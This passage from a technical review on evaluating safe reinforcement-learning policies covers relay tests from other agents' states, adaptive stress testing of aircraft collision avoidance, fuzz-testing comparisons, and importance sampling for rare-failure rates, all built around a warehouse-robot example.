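A tester who uses such starts should record harm separately from task success. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) started a cart balancing a pole at different points on its track. The agent reached its goals less often from starts near the edge, because a separate safety policy took control there most of the time. The low success rate from those starts is a sign that the protection is working. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) also measures the two separately, for robot arms. When it changed where objects were placed, one model's success rate fell to 56.3% and its rate of physical safety violations rose to 6.3%, and neither figure could have been worked out from the other.

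### One filled line segment

Witty and colleagues' best-known demonstration uses Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and earns points the first time it crosses each line segment. The game ends if the player touches any of five moving enemies. The researchers rebuilt the game so they could change its contents, then trained agents on the screen images until their scores stopped improving, after about 50 million actions.

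They then started an agent from its usual position with one of the 88 segments already filled in and nothing else changed. The agent could never have seen this state, because in the normal game a segment fills only after the player has crossed it, and by then the player and the enemies have moved. The agent's reward fell by an order of magnitude, even though the change should make the game slightly easier by leaving one segment fewer to complete.

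The same thing happened in a larger set of tests in which the researchers filled one to four segments or moved the player to a random free position. In recordings, the agent mostly stood still, and it often died without crossing a single segment. It did better in off-policy states than in these unreachable ones. It entered the off-policy states after random actions or by taking over from people and other agents.

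To check whether the changed games were simply harder, the researchers trained new agents in each version. Agents trained with filled segments reached 77% of the reward that the original agent earned in the normal game, and those trained with random starting positions reached 90%, so most of the loss in those two versions was avoidable. Agents trained with some of the enemies removed reached only 14%, so that version is a poor test of the original agent.

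The agent's own estimate of its future reward was of little help. In ordinary games the estimate was sometimes slightly too high and sometimes slightly too low, but in off-policy and unreachable states it was always too high. If a cost estimate is similarly optimistic, it will be too low in the states where a tester most needs a warning.

Amidar has no constraint cost, and the agent used a network type current in 2018. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a policy can perform well on every state it normally visits and still collapse after a harmless-looking change.

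### Relay evaluation

A larger study tested policies only in states where other trained agents had been doing well. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents to run, 10 for each combination of four simulated bodies and four training algorithms. The bodies were Humanoid, which has two legs, arms and a torso; Walker2d, a flat two-legged figure; Hopper, which has one leg; and Ant, which has four legs. Two of the algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC), are standard choices in reinforcement learning.

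The test works like a relay race. One agent, the "stranger", controls the body first:

1. The stranger completes 200 runs, and the researchers keep the 100 with the highest reward.
2. They pick five moments from each of these runs, all at least 500 steps before the end.
3. The agent under test takes over at each of these moments.
4. It passes if it keeps going for another 500 steps. It fails if the simulator stops the run, usually because the body has fallen over.

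The researchers used every agent both as the stranger and as the agent under test. For comparison, they also restarted each stranger from its own states.

| Body | Algorithm | Failures from the agent's own states | Failures from states of other agents with the same algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | PPO | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Humanoid | SAC | 0.92% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | PPO | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Walker2d | SAC | 0.78% | 26.9% |
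| Hopper | PPO | 0.85% | 56.5% |
| Hopper | SAC | 0.37% | 32.6% |
| Ant | PPO | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Ant | SAC | 0.63% | 2.7% |

The agents in each row learned the same task with the same body and differ only in the random numbers used in training. Yet on every body except Ant, they failed from more than a quarter of the states where another agent had left off. The worst result came from a third algorithm, TD3, whose Humanoid agents failed from 96.2% of the states reached by one group of strangers.

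The comparison column also gives a lower bound on avoidable failures. The best possible policy would fail no more often than the stranger, so at least 78 of PPO's 81.6 percentage points of failure on Humanoid were avoidable. The tester in a relay test doesn't need to know the best possible policy, because one other policy that copes with the state is enough to show that failure was avoidable.

Lan and colleagues watched recordings to see why the agents fell. Each Humanoid agent held its upper body in its own fixed posture and balanced in a way that suited that posture. An agent that took over from another had to change the posture without losing balance, which it had never practised. Most falls came soon after the takeover. In the test of SAC against SAC on Humanoid, agents failed from 31% of the states within 100 steps and from 38% within 500. Takeovers hardly affected Ant agents, probably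 because a four-legged body is hard to tip over.

Some of these failures might be counted only because the simulator stops a run when the body is leaning but could still recover. To check this, the researchers let the SAC agents continue after a "fall" and counted a failure only if the reward over 500 steps stayed below 500, where about 2,800 is normal. On Humanoid, the agents still failed from 31% of the states reached by other SAC agents. The 38.0% average has a standard deviation of 33.9 points, because the agents ranged from some that took over quite reliably to some that nearly always fell.

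SAC agents' estimates of future reward partly predicted failure. On Humanoid, the estimates averaged 590 in the agents' own states. In states reached by other agents, they averaged 305 where the SAC agents went on to succeed and 103 where they failed. The ranges for success and failure overlap heavily, so the estimate is a weak predictor for any single state. This is compatible with the finding from Amidar, since an estimate can drop in unfamiliar states and still be too high.

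### Training from the same kinds of start

If a policy fails in a state because it was never trained there, the natural remedy is to train it there. Witty and colleagues tried this by beginning each training game with 50 random actions. The resulting Amidar agent earned nearly twice as much reward as the original agent from human starts and in all the changed versions of the game, and it did better in every condition.

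Lan and colleagues first trained new SAC agents that often started from states reached by previously trained agents. On Humanoid, with 16 source agents, the failure rate in relays with SAC strangers fell from 38.0% to 13.2%. With only one source agent, it rose to 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent learned the source agent's habits as well as its own. Training 16 extra agents also takes a lot of compute.

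Their second method, *self-trajectory augmentation*, uses only the agent's own earlier runs. During training it stores states from these runs if the next 50 steps earned a high reward. About 90% of training runs then start from a stored state and last 100 steps, and the rest start in the usual place. To choose a stored state, the algorithm draws five and takes the one with the lowest estimated future reward. These tend to be states that the agent once handled well but has since become unsure of, as one would expect if later updates overwrite earlier skills.

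For Humanoid, the failure rate fell from 38.0% to 5.8% when starting from the states of other SAC agents, and from 83.8% to 25.2% when starting from those of the hardest group of unfamiliar agents. Performance from the usual start did not get worse, and the agents needed no additional training steps. Much of the improvement came from choosing the least familiar state, since picking stored states at random gave a failure rate of 19.7%. On Hopper, using states from the 16 extra agents worked better than using states from the agent's own history. The researchers compared several values of one setting in relay tests and used different values for different bodies, so the results may slightly overstate the benefit.

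The strangers in the final test had not supplied any of the training states. This matters because an agent that trains from a fixed list of difficult starts can learn that list, and its results on those starts are then little evidence of how it performs in other states. The same applies to König and colleagues' retraining from regions that a verifier had flagged, and each new policy has to be verified again.

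Weltevrede and colleagues offer an explanation of why wider practice can help even in states that training cannot reach. Their *Explore-Go* method begins each training episode with an exploration phase of random length, then uses the state the agent ends up in as its starting state. In their example, an agent has to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid in four training tasks, each with its own background colour and starting position. Along the best routes, each colour always appears with the same correct direction, so an ordinary PPO agent can learn to choose its direction by colour, and it fails when the colour is new. An agent that has also practised in the rest of the grid has seen each colour with several correct directions, so it has to use its position instead, and it performs much better with new colours.

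### Do constrained policies behave the same way?

The results from Amidar and the relay tests are several years old and concern lost reward and falls. None of the agents had trained under a cost limit. A constrained policy might do better from unusual starts because it has learned to avoid danger, or worse because it has little practice escaping it.

Li and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They trained policies with several methods for three flight tasks: a small drone that follows a circle within a narrow band of altitude, a more complex drone that must settle at a target, and a fixed-wing aircraft that must stabilise close to the ground. Each method also learned an estimate of which starting states are safe. They applied this estimate to many starting states, then ran the policy from each to see whether it broke the constraint at any step.

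One of the methods, CAL, limits only the average cost. In all three tasks, it had the highest share of starts that it classified as safe but from which its policy then broke the constraint. Methods that train for safety in every state mostly did better, though some did so partly by classifying fewer states as safe. This supports the argument that a limit on the average gives little control over particular states. But the measure depends on both the policy and the accuracy of its safety estimate, so it does not give the failure rate of a policy that meets its cost limit.

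Other recent experiments change the environment instead of the starting position. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used a diabetes simulator and found that policies that met their constraints in training frequently violated safety requirements on new patients. In Weltevrede and colleagues' terms, a new patient is an unreachable state, because no insulin dose the policy chooses can change which patient it is treating.

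In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) tested SafeVLA, a robot policy trained with a Lagrangian cost penalty, in rooms with new colours and lighting. Its average cost per episode rose from 14.6 to about 22.7 on one navigation task, but fell slightly under new lighting on a task that involved fetching objects, from 8.98 to 8.33. Their own method trains its safety estimate on stored past experience, which includes rare unsafe steps that fresh episodes would mostly lack. They acknowledge that this still requires enough experience near the safety boundary, which is hard to get when unsafe events are very rare.

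None of these studies measures the constraint cost of a policy that meets its limit from the usual starts when it begins from other starts that a competent policy survives. Relay evaluation could do this with few changes if the tester recorded constraint cost instead of falls and subtracted the cost that the stranger incurs when it continues from the same state. Until someone does this at scale, the relay results are a reason to test constrained policies from unusual starts, but not a basis for predicting how often such policies will fail.

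### Cost from a state and the chance of reaching it

Suppose the tester places the warehouse robot on the wet ramp 100 times, at the speed and with the load it would normally have. It should have about 80 severe accidents at a cost of 50 each, for an average cost of 40 per episode. The standard deviation of a single episode's cost is 20, so the standard error of the average is 20/√100 = 2. The tester can be fairly confident that the cost-to-go is between 36 and 44.

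These 100 episodes contain no information about how often the robot enters the ramp, because the tester put it there every time. But the harm to expect from the ramp depends on both numbers. If the robot enters it in a fraction p of ordinary episodes, it adds p × 40 to the average cost:

| Share of episodes that enter the ramp | Cost added by the ramp | Total with routine contacts | Within the limit of 0.1? |
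|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 0.45 | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0504 | Yes |

The results on the ramp would look the same in each row. If a tester reported only that the robot "fails 80% of the time on the ramp", a reader couldn't tell whether the robot was at more than four times its limit or at half of it.

Ordinary test episodes can give a rough upper bound on p, the probability that the robot enters the ramp during an episode. If the robot completes 10,000 episodes and never enters the ramp, the rule of three puts that bound at 3 in 10,000. With a cost-to-go of at most 44, the ramp then adds no more than about 0.013 to the average cost per episode, so the ramp alone would not put the robot over its limit. Showing this takes both tests, because the ordinary episodes don't measure the cost of an accident on the ramp and the artificial starts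 don't measure how often the robot gets there.

This is good enough if an accident only leads to a repair bill. If an accident costs 50,000 because it injures a person, the same bound on p means the ramp could add as much as 12 to the expected cost per episode. The tester then needs a far better estimate of p, which more starts on the ramp will not provide.

The choice of starting state needs care as well. "On the ramp" covers many states, with different speeds, loads and directions, and the cost-to-go can differ greatly between them. The cost that the ramp adds is really a sum over the states in which the robot first enters it:

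$$\text{cost added by the ramp}=\sum_{s}P(\text{first enters the ramp in state } s)\,V_C^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the robot has an accident in 80% of cases when it reaches the ramp at its usual speed, but in only 10% when it starts there from a standstill. A tester who starts it on the ramp will measure a cost-to-go of 5 instead of 40. It is better to start the robot in the aisle that leads to the ramp, so that the policy determines its speed, or to test a range of speeds and report each result.

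### Are artificial starts too unrealistic?

A developer could reasonably object that these tests penalise a policy for failing at something it never has to do. As Weltevrede and colleagues explain, a policy for a single fixed task earns the highest possible reward if it acts optimally in the states it visits, and training it for other states may waste some of the network's capacity. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) found that a simulated racing drone trained to fly any track was 14.5% slower than drones trained on a single track, when those specialists flew their own tracks. The specialists seemed to memorise one sequence of movements and did not generalise to other tracks, but a specialist is the better choice if the drone will only ever race on one track.

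The objection holds as long as the policy's own choices alone determine which states it reaches. In a warehouse, a blocked aisle can force the robot onto a route it has never taken, and a worker can push it aside or steer it remotely before returning control to the policy. Lan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes over from a human driver mid-journey and cannot choose its speed or position at the handover. Starting such a system in states taken from human driving is more realistic than starting it in a parking space.

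A failure rate from artificial starts depends on where the starts come from. When Lan and colleagues took Humanoid states from other agents trained with randomly varied settings, SAC agents failed 16.6% of the time instead of 38.0%, possibly because some of those other agents ran more slowly and were easier to take over from. Neither rate predicts how often a SAC agent would fall in use. A developer can learn more by comparing two policies on the same starts, or by examining failures in particular states.

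Some artificial states are also impossible. A simulator may allow a tester to place a robot halfway inside a shelf, or to give it a speed that its motors could not produce. A policy with a memory of earlier steps also starts on the ramp with no record of having driven there. Replaying a sequence of actions from the usual start, as Tappler and colleagues do, avoids impossible states and lets the policy observe the whole approach. The same technique works for language-model agents, where the tester replays a transcript. Replay cannot produce unreachable states, however, so a tester who wants to know how the policy behaves in a different building has to change the environment.

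## Searching for environment conditions that make the policy fail

So far, the tester has known about the wet ramp and only had to put the robot on it. In a real warehouse, the floor, the load, the lighting, the shelf layout and the movements of workers all vary, and the dangerous combination may be one nobody has thought of. A tester with a simulator can use a program to search for it by repeatedly changing these conditions and concentrating on changes that make the robot do worse.

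### The search problem

*Environment parameters* are settings that the policy does not control, such as friction or the behaviour of other vehicles. Write e for one combination of them and J_C(π; e) for the policy's expected constraint cost under that combination. An ordinary test estimates an average over conditions, and a search looks for the maximum:

$$\text{ordinary test: }\ \mathbb{E}_{e\sim p}\left[J_C(\pi;e)\right]\qquad\qquad\text{search: }\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}J_C(\pi;e)$$

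Here p is the distribution of conditions in the test, and 𝓔 is the *allowed set*, for example all friction coefficients from 0.2 to 0.8 with up to five workers in the building. A condition's rarity does not affect the maximum, as long as the condition is in the allowed set.

Changed conditions usually last for the whole episode, unlike a changed starting state. A robot that starts on the ramp leaves it after a few seconds, but a slippery floor affects it wherever it goes. Testers often vary both at once, and some experiments below vary only the start. The search changes the warehouse itself to test how the policy copes with real but unusual conditions. An attack on the policy's observations alters only the camera image, to test whether false information misleads the policy.

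A third related approach is robust reinforcement learning, which *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) defines as learning policies with the best worst-case performance against a range of adversarial environments. The method in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) repeatedly identifies a worst-case model of the environment and uses it to guide the search for a better policy. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) generates states whose safety is uncertain and trains the policy further on them. Both methods change the policy in response to what the search finds, whereas a test has to keep the policy fixed so that its results still apply to that policy.

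### Adaptive stress testing

Friction can stay constant for an episode, but a worker or another vehicle can do something new at every step. With ten options at each of 50 steps there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences, far too many to try. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore turn the search into a reinforcement learning problem of its own. The system under test stays fixed, and a second learner controls the environment. The learner's actions are *disturbances*, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft. One run goes as follows:

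1. The simulator starts from a given initial state.
2. The learner chooses a disturbance x_t.
3. The system under test responds. The simulator reports how likely the disturbance was, p(x_t | s_t), and whether a failure has occurred.
4. The learner receives log p(x_t | s_t) as its reward for the step, so an unlikely disturbance costs it more than a likely one.
5. The run ends with a failure or at a time limit. A failure earns a fixed bonus, often zero. Without a failure, the learner loses an amount d, the *miss distance*, which measures how far the run was from failing.

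Over thousands of runs the learner changes its choices to increase the total. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure the highest total goes to the most likely sequence of disturbances:

$$\max_{x_0,x_1,\ldots}\ \prod_{t}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

The miss distance lets the learner distinguish a near miss from an uneventful run. Without it, the learner may settle for likely disturbances and never find a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. They applied Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for tasks where rewards give little guidance, to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian. It found failures without using the distance between the two, in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve. Constraint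 cost presents the same difficulty if every clean episode has zero cost, because the cost alone does not show whether the search is getting closer to an accident.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had it only as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. Their learner therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and could return to an earlier situation by replaying the same seeds. To choose among seeds they used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and spends more runs on promising branches. (For self-driving cars, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning finds likelier failures than tree search, and finds them more efficiently.)

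A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. The learner steered every run towards a collision, so the 18% is not an accident rate. In about six million ordinary simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had near collisions in fewer than 2 of every 10,000.

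### The worst failure and the most likely one

Suppose that the warehouse robot can cause harm in the following ways. The bumps into boxes are part of its routine minor contacts.

| Failure | Chance per episode | Cost | Logarithm of the chance | Added to the average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bumps into a fallen box | 1 in 100 | 2 | −4.6 | 0.02 |
| Has an accident on the wet ramp | 8 in 1,000,000 | 50 | −11.7 | 0.0004 |
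| Hits a worker during a power cut | 1 in 100,000,000 | 2,000 | −18.4 | 0.00002 |

A search for the highest cost returns the power cut. Adaptive stress testing returns the box if the tester counts every contact as a failure. Lee and colleagues' reward does not distinguish between degrees of failure, so the search gets no extra reward for going on to the ramp or the power cut. If the tester counts only costs of 50 or more as failures, adaptive stress testing returns the ramp.

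*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) uses a reward that depends on both severity and likelihood. The search result depends on how the reward combines them. If it adds the logarithm of a failure's cost to the logarithm of its probability, the sum is the logarithm of the failure's contribution to average cost, so the search returns the box again. A tester worried about rare severe accidents would do better to set a minimum severity and look for the most likely failure above it.

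The penalty for a run without failure must also be set carefully. Suppose the tester counts only costs of 50 or more as failures, gives no bonus for failure and measures the miss distance in metres. An ordinary episode in which the robot passes one metre from a rack scores about −1, while the accident on the ramp scores −11.7. Training will therefore favour the uneventful episode. Lee and colleagues note that the gap between the bonus and the penalty has to be large enough for failures to score higher than runs without failure. Here the gap has to exceed 11.7, which the tester would not know in advance.

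### From mazes to fuzz testing

*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, an early study by Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, showed that such searches can expose failures in agents with excellent average scores. The agents had to find a goal in procedurally generated 3D mazes, seen in first person, a task on which agents had recently reached human-level performance on average. By optimising the structure of the mazes, the researchers found some in which the agents failed to reach the goal at all, including surprisingly simple ones. The failures carried over to other agents, even those with significantly different network architectures. This suggests that the cause was not specific to one network, and may have been something the agents shared, such as the kind of maze they trained on.

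Many later methods come from *fuzzing*, a technique in software testing that runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which ones make it crash. For a policy, the input is a starting state or a set of environment parameters. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared five fuzzing methods with random testing:

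- **MDPFuzz** makes small changes to earlier inputs and favours those where a small change has a large effect on the reward.
- **CureFuzz** favours unfamiliar situations, which it recognises by the prediction error of a neural network.
- **G-Model** trains a generative model on normal cases and then steers it towards unusual outcomes.
- **SeqDivFuzz** stops a test early if the sequence of states resembles earlier ones.
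- **QDFuzz** looks for failures and for variety in behaviour at the same time.

They chose agents that seldom fail in random tests:

| Task | What the tests varied | What counted as a crash | Failure rate in random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | The car's starting position | Not reaching the hilltop within 200 steps | 1.1% |
| BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot | 15 values, including the terrain | Falling within 300 steps | 1.6% |
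| CARLA, a driving simulator | 63 values, including weather and other vehicles | A collision, or not arriving within 200 steps | 7.2% |

Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated every experiment five times. They counted two crashes as different if either the input or the resulting sequence of states differed. The next table gives the average number of crashes and the share of tests that ended in a crash.

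| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |

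MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every task, but on MountainCar it found only 2% more than random testing. Random testing came second in both simpler tasks, well ahead of some elaborate methods. Speed explains much of its success. On BipedalWalker, random testing ran about 445,000 tests, while SeqDivFuzz ran 7,400 because it spent so long calculating between tests. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also discarded inputs so strictly that they had none left before the 12-hour runs ended.

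On CARLA the simulator itself is slow, so each method ran roughly 2,000 tests and the choice of conditions mattered more. Random testing fell to fourth place. MDPFuzz found 85% more crashes than random testing, although its standard deviation between runs was more than half its average. The percentage of tests that find a failure is more useful for physical robots, because each test is expensive. By that measure, QDFuzz was the best method on BipedalWalker.

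The number of crashes says little about how many different weaknesses a method has found. Kang and colleagues therefore grouped the crashes twice, first by the conditions that caused them and then by how the agent behaved:

| Method | MountainCar: conditions / behaviour | BipedalWalker: conditions / behaviour | CARLA: conditions / behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 15.8 | 2.0 / 6.2 |
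| MDPFuzz | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 13.0 | 4.0 / 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 12.0 / 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.8 / 2.0 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 16.4 | 4.0 / 4.2 |

A score of 2 is probably the lowest possible, because the measure used to choose the number of groups requires at least two. MDPFuzz's 291 crashes on CARLA got this score for variety in behaviour, while random testing found about six groups with roughly half as many crashes. On BipedalWalker, random testing almost matched the best method. Varied conditions also don't always produce varied behaviour. SeqDivFuzz's crashes on BipedalWalker fell into eight groups of conditions but only two groups of behaviour.

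### Rarer failures

None of these agents had a cost limit, and a MountainCar "crash" only means that the car ran out of time. The agents also failed often enough for a few hundred random tests to reveal a problem. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about a failure like the one on the ramp.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how many tests different methods needed to find a first failure in agents that failed 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. On Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, random testing needed 492 tests on average, compared with 658 for G-Model, 1,617 for QDFuzz, 2,183 for CureFuzz and 2,341 for MDPFuzz. Random testing also needed fewer tests than all four on Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad. It needed 533, while G-Model needed 836 and the other three needed 567 to 616.

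This is because these methods mostly rely on the reward to guide the search. Every successful Cart Pole episode earns the same reward, so it gives no guidance until a failure has occurred. On Lunar Lander, some safe starts earn low rewards and draw the search away from the dangerous ones. On Mountain Car, the reward does help, because low rewards surround the region of failures. MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests there, compared with 2,177 for random testing, but the 96 do not include the 2,000 successful runs it was given as preparation.

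Lin and colleagues' method, PRT, does not use the reward. The tester says which conditions look hardest, such as a high initial speed, and the method tries those first while spreading its tests evenly over the allowed set. It needed 63 tests on Cart Pole, 70 on Lunar Lander, and 444 on Mountain Car, where the guess about the hardest conditions was slightly off. For the warehouse robot, a tester would probably name wet floors and heavy loads, so such a method could reach the ramp quickly, but it would help less with a danger that nobody suspects.

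### Was the failure avoidable?

A search, like artificial starting states, can produce conditions in which no policy could succeed, such as shelves that completely block the route. Kang and colleagues therefore count a crash only if an independently trained reference policy completes the task under the same conditions. In random tests, their reference policies never failed on MountainCar or BipedalWalker and failed in 2.5% of cases on CARLA.

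If the reference policy fails too, the check discards the crash, whether the conditions were impossible or both policies have the same weakness. On CARLA, if the reference policy fails only where the tested agent also fails, the check discards 2.5 of every 7.2 failures in random tests, or about a third. The share could be larger in a guided search, which looks for difficult conditions. Results from Ruderman and colleagues' mazes suggest that shared weaknesses are common. These are arguably the most worrying, since replacing the policy with another of the same type would not remove them.

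In their aircraft tests, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace. The learner earned a reward when ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten highest-scoring runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near collision that occurred only with ACAS X. When they reversed the reward, 39 runs contained one that occurred only with TCAS. This agrees with other evidence that ACAS X is safer.

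But an ordinary search, without the comparison, had found a different problem in encounters between three aircraft. The systems coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages and then identical instructions, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers of both systems were working on this flaw. A search for failures that occur only in ACAS X would probably have missed it.

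*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) uses several reference policies and keeps a test if at least one passes it. A test's difficulty score is the share of policies that fail it, or zero if they all fail. With five policies, a test that four fail scores 0.8, the maximum, and a test that all five fail scores zero and is discarded. If a sixth policy then passes the discarded test, the test's score rises to 0.83. Using more policies reduces the risk of discarding a solvable test but cannot eliminate it.

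Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by checking beforehand that even the hardest conditions in the allowed set have a solution. This works when someone knows which conditions are hardest. Otherwise, a tester can keep a separate list of the rejected failures for an engineer to review. For a policy with a cost limit, the reference policy should also have to stay within that limit, because a robot that reaches its destination by scraping along the shelves doesn't show that the conditions were safe to drive in.

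### Can a tester rely on the search?

**The set of allowed conditions is partly arbitrary.** Lee and colleagues observe that an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane at the last moment, so every policy fails if the set is wide enough. A very narrow set lets almost every policy pass. Ordinary tests also depend on someone's choice of which conditions the simulator produces and how often. A tester can base the limits on measurements from real warehouses and report how the worst cost changes as the set grows. If the robot stays within its cost limit down to a friction coefficient of 0.3 and exceeds it below that, a customer can measure the floor's friction and decide whether the robot is suitable. Adaptive stress testing needs no sharp boundary because it penalises unlikely events instead of excluding them, but its results depend on how accurate the probabilities in its model are.

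**Implausible failures** are a drawback of this search. In some of the encounters that Lee and colleagues found, one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another just as they were about to pass. Pilots very rarely fly like this, and even less often than in the model, because the simulator left out the early warnings they receive. Making ACAS X react sooner would have reduced this risk but caused more unnecessary alerts. The search returns a complete run, so an engineer can replay an implausible failure and reject it. This takes some working time, which seems acceptable if the same search also finds a flaw like the one with three aircraft.

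Repeated failures do more damage if the developer trains on them. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the BipedalWalker agent on the crashes that each method had found. After the agent was trained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer, but random testing found 15% more and MDPFuzz 31% more. On 1,000 random settings, the agent's failures rose from 16 to 19, and 15 of the 19 were new. Training on the crashes from SeqDivFuzz, which had found by far the fewest, reduced the number found by all six methods, by between 2% and 80%.

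A tester should therefore group failures before counting them, and check a repaired policy with a method that wasn't used in the repair. Combining methods from the start also helps, because the initial inputs that led to crashes hardly overlapped between methods.

An unsuccessful search is harder to interpret. In the 82 encounters where Lee and colleagues found no near collision, either none was possible or the search missed it. When Lin and colleagues tested an agent on Mountain Car, G-Model found no failure in 19 of 20 attempts of 100,000 tests each, although the agent fails in 56 of 100,000 random tests. If 100,000 random tests found no failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3 in 100,000. The same result from tests selected by a search gives no such bound, because those tests are not a fair sample of ordinary conditions.

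The best remedy is to test the search as well, by running it with the same budget on an older version of the policy with known rare failures, or on a copy with a deliberately planted one. If the search reliably finds these failures, then finding none in the new policy is evidence that it has no similar ones. Reserving part of the budget for random testing adds an upper bound on the failure rate, and in Kang and colleagues' two simpler tasks it would have only slightly reduced the number of crashes found. When a search does find failures, the tester still has to correct for how the search chose its conditions before using those failures to estimate a rate.

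## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A search favours tests that are likely to fail, so the fraction that fail is not the policy's failure rate in ordinary conditions. *Importance sampling* can estimate that rate from guided tests. The tester runs hard cases more often than they ordinarily occur, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for the extra runs.

### Weighting each failure

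Suppose the warehouse robot takes the wet ramp only when rain coincides with a blocked aisle, and the simulator produces this combination in 1 of 100,000 episodes. The tester runs 1,000 episodes and forces rain and a blocked aisle in half of them. About 400 of those 500 end in a severe accident. The tester has made the combination 50,000 times more common, so each accident should count as 1/50,000 of an accident. The weighted total is 0.008 accidents in 1,000 episodes, or 8 per million episodes, which is the robot's true rate.

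In general, let x stand for the conditions that the tester controls, such as the starting state or the weather. Write p(x) for how often x occurs in ordinary episodes and q(x) for how often the tester chooses it. Statisticians call q the *proposal distribution*. If Y_i is 1 when test i ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n tests is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,Y_i,\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

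The same conditions do not always lead to the same outcome, so let f(x) be the probability of failure under conditions x. The true failure rate is then μ = Σ p(x)f(x). The expected value of one weighted result is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[w(x)\,Y\right]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,f(x)=\mu$$

The proposal cancels out, so the estimator is *unbiased*, which means that if the tester repeated the test many times, the estimates would average to the true rate. This works only if every condition that can occur and lead to failure has some chance of being drawn. If q(x) is zero for one of them, it drops out of the sum and the estimate is too low on average.

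The tester also has to know p(x). If rain is twice as common at the customer's warehouse as in the simulator, the robot will have about twice as many accidents on the ramp as estimated, no matter how many tests were run.

The same formula also estimates the average constraint cost J_C if Y is the cost of the episode instead of a 0 or 1.

### Which conditions to test most

Many proposals give an unbiased estimate, but some give a much more precise one than others. The variance of the estimate is

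$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x\frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}-\mu^2\right)$$

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, prove that the best proposal, when the tester controls only the initial conditions, is the original density times the square root of the failure probability:

$$q^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}}{\sum_{x'}p(x')\sqrt{f(x')}}$$

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The sum in the variance is at least the square of Σ p(x)√f(x), and it equals that square when q is proportional to p(x)√f(x).

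For example, a policy that fails with probability 1 in 1,000 from 1% of starts and 1 in 10 million from the rest has an overall failure rate of about 1 in 100,000.

| | Hard starts | Other starts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary episodes, p | 1% | 99% |
| Probability of failure, f | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| p × √f | 0.000316 | 0.000313 |
| Share of tests under the best proposal | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.02 | 2 |

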